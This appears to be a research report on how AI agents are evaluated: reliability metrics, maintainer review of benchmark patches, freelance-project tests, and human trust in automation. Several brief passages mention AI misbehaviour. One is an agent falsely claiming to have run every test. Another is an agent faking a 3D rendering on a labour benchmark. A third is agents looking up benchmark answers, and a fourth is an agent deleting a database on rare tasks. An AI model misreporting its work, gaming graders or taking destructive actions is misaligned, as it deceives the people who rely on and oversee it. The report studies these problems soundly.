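The two action metrics can give different results for the same pair of runs. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in another. Both runs use each action equally often, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes changes at two of the four positions, so the order scores 0.5. The difference in order matters to anyone who has to review or undo what the agent did.

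Each robustness metric is a ratio. For reworded prompts it is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded prompts}}{\text{accuracy with original prompts}},\ 1\right)$$

so an agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The ratio compares averages, which gives it a weakness of its own. An agent that solves eight tasks with one wording and a largely different eight with another still scores a perfect 1.

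The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and a task with several violations gets the weight of its most severe one. Unlike a success rate, the score reflects how much damage a failure does.

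Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall reliability score, but leave safety out. If safety were a fourth equal part, an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, and its overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than if it were perfectly safe. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that high scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in it.

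The safety score also hides differences between agents. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. A buyer therefore needs to know both how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are, and preferably the number of violations at each level of severity.

### Calibration and discrimination

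An agent that fails one task in five is easier to use if its stated confidence indicates which one. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the agent's success rate, so a well-calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. Evaluators measure discrimination with AUROC, the share of all possible success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

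Suppose agents C and D both complete eight of ten tasks. C reports 80% confidence on every task, while D reports 60% on the eight it completes and 50% on the two it fails.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Agent C's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't use it to choose which work to check. Agent D's confidence is too low when it succeeds and too high when it fails, but an owner who sends every result with confidence below 55% to a person will catch both failures. Agent D is therefore better for deciding which results to check, though agent C is better for forecasting the total number of mistakes.

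The Brier score, defined here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both properties. It is the only one of the three predictability metrics included in the overall reliability score, and it barely distinguishes agents C and D. It also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that reports its own average success rate on every task scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.95 if it is 95%, even though its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail in either case.

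### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, in which an assistant browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short answer. They also used the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and changed the format of dates, times and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, because users of commercial models generally can't see internal probabilities.

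The results differ between versions of the work. In an earlier preprint, the formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous, so a task solved four times out of five got the same score as one solved twice. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains the mistake. The formula divided a small-sample estimate of variance by the largest variance possible at that success rate. For pass-or-fail results, this ratio always exceeds 1 when runs disagree, so the consistency came out negative and the software set it to zero. With the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04.

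The final version also blocks ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that stored them alongside the question and copies on public websites. This affects reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will probably get the same result every time.

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Two of OpenAI's models show what happened on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

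| Metric | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points while outcome consistency hardly changed. With five runs per task, a consistency of 0.829 means that between 18% and 27% of the tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Most of the gain in overall reliability came from better confidence estimates. But GPT-5.5's estimates scored only slightly better than a constant 79.5% confidence would have, with a Brier score of 0.844 instead of 0.837.

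Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents chose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources was also hard to predict, especially on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination scores on GAIA ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. Many agents have become better at estimating how often they will fail, but not at identifying which tasks they will fail. Discrimination on τ-bench had also been poor to begin with. When the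 researchers kept only the answers in which an agent was most confident, accuracy for most models rose no more than it would have with a random selection.

Rewording questions reduced agents' accuracy more than tool failures did, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its accuracy when users phrased their questions differently. Robustness to faults was close to 1 for most agents.

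The fault test may have been too easy. It triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls per run would finish about two thirds of its runs without getting an error, so high scores on this metric are weak evidence that an agent can handle an outage.

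On τ-bench, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and serious violations were rare. However, GPT-5.5 broke a rule slightly more often than the older GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5's compliance score covers the 130 basic runs, it is based on about eight violations, too few to conclude that GPT-5.5 is less safe.

### Does greater ability make reliability redundant?

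An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers could concentrate on accuracy and let reliability follow only if accuracy were perfect, and current agents don't approach that on realistic tasks. They expect the gap to persist because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until it closes, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

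When an agent's average success rate is high, measuring its outcome consistency separately adds little. If the success rate is $a$, outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. At 80% that minimum is 0.36, which leaves a wide range of possible values, but at 95% it is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. A high success rate doesn't limit how severe the failures are, however. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks may delete a database on the remaining 1%, and may report high confidence while doing so. Severity and discrimination become more important as the success rate rises, because people are then less likely to check each result.

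Reliability appears to lag behind accuracy partly because of how the overall reliability score is scaled. On Princeton's dashboard, accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent can still score 0.69 because consistent failure counts as consistency and the robustness ratios compare an agent only with itself. A score that starts this high has less room to improve, so its line on a graph is flatter. The individual metrics are better evidence of a lag. Outcome consistency barely moves while accuracy rises by 19 points, and that shortfall doesn't depend on the overall score's scale.

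### When is consistency unwanted?

Someone who asks for product name ideas doesn't want the same list every time. The drop in DeepSWE-preview's accuracy at temperature zero suggests that variety can also help an agent find a solution. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users can give a metric less weight, or leave it out, when it conflicts with their purpose. They single out consistency of actions, which helps an auditor but may make an agent less able to adapt to obstacles.

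That answer is reasonable for ideas and working methods, but outcome consistency also has a problem on tasks with a correct answer, because it rewards repeated failure as much as repeated success. An agent that always fails a task scores 1. If an upgrade lets it succeed in two runs out of five, its score on that task falls to 0.04, even though the new version is better. On Princeton's GAIA page, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the best in the test. Readers should therefore look at the metric next to accuracy, or use pass^k, which gives no credit for repeated failure.

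Adjustable weights also let a developer choose the combination that flatters its own agent. Publishing all twelve results makes that harder to do unnoticed.

### Limits of the reliability scores

GAIA and τ-bench cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and the study used only one scaffold for each. Products such as Claude Code may have quite different reliability profiles. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which they acknowledge may overstate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to reach their best accuracy.

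GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% comes from 130 runs on only 26 airline tasks, with five runs per task. Most tasks ended the same way in all five runs, so the 95% margin of error for accuracy on similar tasks is nearly fourteen points either way. Treating the runs as independent, rather than clustered by task, would give a margin of about seven points.

Some of GPT-4o's reworded prompts change more than the wording. One of GAIA's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which does part of the agent's reasoning for it. Other versions could lose information. An agent's prompt robustness therefore depends on how well GPT-4o paraphrases as well as on how well the agent understands users.

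GPT-4o also judged every violation, with no systematic check against human judgement. It scored severity from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the scores into three levels. The judge's instructions describe a score from 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion treats scores in that range as medium and gives them half weight. A company that handles medical records would probably choose a different weight, which could change its ranking of agents.

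Engineers who work on physical systems usually ask for a more specific claim than any of these scores provides. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that nobody can yet supply these for agents in general, which may encounter any website, tool or request. They offer their metrics as a working substitute while the formal methods develop.

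The two positions are compatible if the claim concerns one deployment. An airline can list its agent's tools, permissions and types of request, and decide what counts as a failure, even though nobody could do this for every possible use of the same model. Its definition of failure would affect the score. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. GAIA marks an answer correct only if it matches the stored one, so an agent that reports it couldn't find the answer scores zero for accuracy, the same as an agent that invents one.

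## Do benchmark scores predict useful work outside the test?

An agent can pass the same test every time and still produce work that its user doesn't want. Suppose a program rounds a price wrongly, and an agent fixes it by copying a forty-line function into a new file and changing one line. The tests check the price, which is now right, so the grader correctly reports success. But the project's maintainer would probably send the patch back, because it leaves two nearly identical functions to maintain.

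The tests in this example work correctly, because the agent did what the task required, but the task required less than the user needs. People who take over an agent's work also want code that follows the project's conventions and that they can read and change later, along with an honest account of what the agent did. An agent that claims to have run every test when it ran only one gets the same score as one that tells the truth.

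Let $q$ be the share of tasks an agent passes and $m$ the share of those passes that a user would accept. If the user would reject everything that fails the tests, the share of useful work is

$$u = q \times m$$

A benchmark reports only $q$. Measuring $m$ requires showing the work to the people who would have to live with it.

### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026, METR had four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's tests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it into the project or ask for changes.

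The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. Without knowing who had written each patch, they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided every agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with accepted patches on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. This correction for grader error assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the agents' true rates are lower than the adjusted ones.

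After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

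The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the baseline would run from about 55% to 81%. The average gap would be about 16 points with a 55% baseline and about 30 points with an 81% baseline, so it would still be large.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected some patches mainly for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. They rejected others mainly because the patches broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. Of these faults, only poor quality is something the tests weren't designed to measure. A patch that passes without fixing the problem is an ordinary false pass, so the 24 points reflect both weak tests and needs that no test covered.

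The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that hadn't solved the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, although on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, it failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved patch quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. Maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Opus 4, so a buyer who looked only at the tests would have rated the two about equal.

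The procedure helped the agents in some ways, since METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told maintainers to overlook missing tests. It also put them at a disadvantage, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents have a fundamental limit, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current ones.

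METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 27 tasks, it found one where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's engineers found overly strict tests far more often among the hard tasks they audited, so this assumption probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were.

### Whole freelance projects

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on much larger jobs. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, cover fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

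An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring lists, but found that work could satisfy the items on a list and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all deliveries, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives higher rates for newer models: 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By October 2026 the best agents managed about a fifth of the projects, according to IT Brew. The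 Center also gave the newer models stronger scaffolds, so better models don't account for the whole rise.

The index suggests that a high score on a coding benchmark is weak evidence that agents can do remote work in general. It doesn't show how much any particular benchmark overstates agents' abilities, because the tasks differ. SWE-bench, for example, doesn't test whether a model can draw a floor plan. METR's study gives clearer evidence of overstatement because it compares test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches.

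Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 95% agreement between evaluators who each accept only 2.5% of deliveries. The researchers rechecked every accepted delivery, which guards against work being wrongly accepted but not wrongly rejected.

With success this rare, the automation rate is also a poor guide to which agent is better. Manus completed six projects and Grok 4 completed five. The researchers therefore had evaluators compare pairs of agents' deliveries and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Manus was 98 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, though both were far below the human rating of 1,000. Pairwise comparison can reveal progress among agents that still fail nearly every project.

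Even a perfect score on the index would leave much remote work untested, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two others to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

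To get closer to a real job, researchers at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That is the share of points they earned on a scoring rubric, so Epoch AI couldn't necessarily use 65% of the outputs as they were.

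### Two research questions

Part of research is deciding what evidence would settle a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle them reliably. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for its experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

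The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, although nine of eleven collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the second question, the agent found that none of the handful of possible warning signals it tried worked, and concluded that a model's internal workings offered no usable signal, which the reviewing author called "a huge leap".

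AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the objections that the authors later raised, and the agents' own review step never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. But they were honest about the outcome and dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. By contrast, Mazeika told IT Brew that an agent on the Remote Labor Index might use image generation to fake a 3D rendering.

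A benchmark of research engineering would have measured the part of this work the agents did well. The failure wasn't specific to one model or scaffold, since GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same trouble with the second question in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. But two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

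The experiment has no equivalent of METR's 68%, because the authors didn't grade human papers under the same conditions. Such a baseline would be useful because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are probably too low for ordinary disagreement to explain.

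### From code written to software released

Writing acceptable code is only one step toward releasing software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Some of these tools only complete code as the developer types, while others are agents that work either alongside the developer or alone on an assigned task. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

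| Output | Autocomplete | Agent alongside the developer | Autonomous agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the researchers assigned them no effect on releases. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%. The researchers could also calculate the effect on releases only for the minority of developers who had published one in the weeks before adoption. Still, neither difference alone is likely to explain a fall from 140% to 30%.

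Demirer and colleagues attribute it mainly to the need for people to review, test and publish what the tools write. They fitted a model of software production to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows. A value this far below 1 means more code can't replace much of that work, so even unlimited code would produce only a limited increase in software.

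Under this explanation, an agent's patch could be excellent and still wait in a queue. The study contains no benchmark scores and no direct measure of code quality, so it can't show that graders were wrong about the code. It does show that a company that judges its agents by commits or lines of code will overestimate how much more software it ships. The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users just haven't found them yet.

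Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so because a busy period was coming. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits, well below the 109% for agents. Randomised trials avoid this problem. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) gave a random subset of 4,867 developers at three companies access to autocomplete and found that they completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points. But a METR trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed open-source developers down. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

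### What rising scores still tell us

Benchmark scores can show which agents are more useful even when they misstate how useful each one is. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both the tests and the maintainers' ratings. Newer models also generally did better on the Remote Labor Index, where the best result rose about eightfold in a year. Scores on coding tests and puzzle games rose steeply over the same year.

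Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks. The developers' gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, which kept the same underlying model during the study, had no such rise. The researchers conclude that better models, more than practice with the tool, were the main cause of the rise.

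But any two quantities that grow over time will correlate, whether or not one predicts the other. A harder test of a benchmark is whether it can rank models released at about the same time. METR's data allow a rough version, because it also converted its results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
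| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4, released less than three months earlier, when measured by the tests, but behind it and level with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these horizons are unstable, since most SWE-bench tasks take people similar amounts of time and the fitted curves extend beyond the data. The ratios are rougher still because they come from rounded minutes, but they suggest that scores are more useful for tracking progress over a year or more than for choosing between two current models.

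### A constant offset or a widening gap?

If users' acceptance is always 24 points below the benchmark score, subtracting 24 corrects for the gap, but if the gap keeps growing, forecasts based on scores will get worse every year. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, which it calls weak evidence. For only the best models of their time, the yearly difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference was above 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest, but for scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than the score.

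The gap in percentage points between the benchmark score and the share of all work that users accept can also widen without the benchmark becoming a worse guide. If users always accept half of the passing work, a rise in the score from 30% to 70% widens the gap from 15 points to 35. A better measure is $m$, the share of passing work that users accept. If $m$ fell, agents would be improving at the tests faster than at the work, as one would expect if developers trained them to pass tests and did little else.

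METR's figures are compatible with a constant $m$. Its counts of passing patches imply that the automated score rose from about 32% for the first model to 66% for the last, released some 15 months later, which is roughly 27 points a year. The average adjusted $m$ was about 0.58. If $m$ had stayed at that value, the gap would have widened by 42% of 27 points, or about 11 points a year, close to the 9.6 that METR measured.

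Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, doesn't think the gap will matter for long. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sixfold ratio in the table would mean a delay of 8 to 16 months. His argument holds only if the work that maintainers accept improves as fast as the test results. METR's estimate of the difference between the two doubling times has a confidence interval more than 13 years wide, so its data neither support nor refute his argument.

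Settling this would require measuring $m$ repeatedly. For each new generation of models, maintainers would review patches without knowing their source, using fresh tasks and the same scaffold. Every round would need to include human patches, because METR expects maintainers' standards to shift as agents write more of the code. Letting agents revise their patches in response to comments would show how much of the gap normal review removes.

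Collecting enough data is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9.6 points a year, researchers would need to reduce the standard error from 5.5 to about 3.4, which would take about two and a half times as many reviewed patches over the same period. A longer period would help more, since spreading the same number of patches over models released across two and a half years would roughly halve the standard error. Even then, the cause of a 9.6-point difference would remain unclear unless the researchers also reported $m$ for each model.

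## How do misleading metrics change people's trust in agents?

Most people who deploy an agent can't have experts review hundreds of pieces of its work. They decide how much of its work to check based on a published score, perhaps a demonstration, and whatever they notice once the agent is running.

Suppose checking a finished job costs $10 and catches any mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs $200. Checking pays if the agent fails on more than 5% of jobs. An owner who believes a reported success rate of 97% won't check. If the true rate is 90%, uncaught mistakes cost an average of $20 per job, twice the price of checking. Now suppose the true rate is 97% but the reported rate is 90%. The owner spends $10 per job to prevent an average loss of $6, or passes the agent over and loses the benefit of its work. If the reported and true rates are both above 95% or both below it, the error doesn't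 change the owner's decision.

An inflated score can do further damage once someone exposes it, because people may then stop believing sound scores too.

### Misuse and disuse

Researchers studied these problems in cockpits and factories long before language models. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

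Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but reliance also depends on people's workload and their confidence in their own skill. A questionnaire about trust therefore imperfectly predicts what people will do. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that trust and reliance can diverge.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. This is separate from whether the agent's own confidence is accurate. In their terms, trust has resolution if it rises and falls with the system's capability, and specificity if it attaches to particular functions. A faulty grader can damage resolution by shrinking the measured gap between a good agent and a better one. A single percentage does not improve specificity, because someone who reads that an agent fixes 80% of bugs does not learn how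 often it obeys an instruction to leave the database alone.

### How much should a pass raise belief?

Bayes' rule shows how far a single verdict should change someone's mind. Let $a$ again be the rate at which a grader accepts wrong work and $b$ the rate at which it rejects correct work. Then

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-b}{a}$$

where the odds are the chance that the agent did the job divided by the chance that it didn't. If an agent completes 40% of jobs of this kind, the odds before the verdict are 0.67. A sound grader with $b = 10\%$ and $a = 2\%$ multiplies them by 45, which gives odds of 30, or a 97% chance that the job is done. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong work multiplies them by only 4.5, which gives 75%.

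| Chance before the verdict | After a pass, $a$ = 2% | After a pass, $a$ = 20% | After a pass, $a$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 33% | 14% |
| 40% | 97% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 95% | 86% |

A pass from a weak grader is most misleading on jobs the agent rarely completes, which is where a pass would be most welcome. Rerunning the same tests on the same patch doesn't help, because the result will normally be the same. A pass from a second grader with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the 75% to 93%.

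Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to alarms whose designers overlooked how rare the danger was. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of an agent's harmful actions and 5% of its harmless ones. If one action in 100 is harmful, only about 16% of the alarms will be for harmful actions, and an operator may start ignoring them all.

Readers of a benchmark often don't know $a$. Someone who thinks the grader is equally likely to be sound, with a rate of 2%, or weak, with a rate of 20%, should use the average, 11%, and put the 40% job at 85% after a pass. That estimate is too low if the grader is sound and too high if it is weak. If audits then reveal that four out of five graders are weak, the average $a$ rises to 16.4% and the reader should lower the estimate to 79%, even when the pass came from a sound grader. Discounting good scores after a scandal can therefore be reasonable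 for someone who can't tell the graders apart.

### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Some of the clearest experiments on how stated scores affect trust used systems much simpler than agents. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether a speed-dating participant would want to see a date again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

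In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 dates. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed people their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% generally followed the model more than other participants did. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, but only 1.4% after the screen, so experience weakened the effect without removing it. A bonus of ten cents per correct prediction made no detectable difference.

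People didn't follow the model less after learning that it was less accurate than stated. Even those who had been told it was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after seeing it score 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model's performance with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten it. Because the model was more accurate than almost everyone, the inflated figures probably improved people's predictions by persuading them to defer to it. The low figures were the harmful ones here. An inflated score would be more damaging where people's own judgement was better than the system's.

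Two further experiments varied how accurate the model was when people observed it. In one, with 757 people, those told the model was 90% accurate still relied on it more than those told 60% if they had seen it get every answer right, but not significantly more if they had seen it get only 55% right. The other, with 1,042 different people, compared stated accuracies of 90% and 50%, and the stated figure affected reliance even when people had seen the model get only 55% right. Whatever accuracy they had been told, people also relied on the model more if they had seen it do better.

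The participants were laypeople making low-stakes predictions in one sitting. They also saw the model's true accuracy on the first 20 dates, information that owners of agents seldom get.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

One agent may write code, book travel and answer customers, so trust gained in one job can spread to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated assistant scripted to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. People did ten of each, in varying order. Each time, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant do it, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

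People moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Suppose someone starts with an accuracy estimate of 80% and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen eight results. After watching six successes in ten attempts, they should lower their estimate to 69%, but moving half as far would leave them at 74%. Since belief about accuracy was the main influence on delegation, an owner who starts from an inflated score may keep delegating too much for some time.

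People also carried their estimates over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. That seems too strict for real systems, because a model that does well at one task may be more likely to do well at others. In this experiment, though, the carry-over was misleading because success with pictures came with failure at grammar.

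Slow updating seems to conflict with older research on "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err even though it outperforms human forecasters. Both findings can be true if people lower their estimates only slightly but stop using the system anyway. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. This is relevant to the fear that one discredited score will make people distrust others. However, Richardson's participants saw an algorithm perform badly, which is different from learning that its evaluators had measured it badly.

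### What studies of agents add

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that in most research on trust, a human still made the decisions. Handing over a whole task is different, because the system may also plan and act on the user's behalf.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Its 248 participants used a language-model agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. About half could edit the agent's plan, and about half could approve or correct each action, so some had both kinds of control, some had only one, and some had neither. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome.

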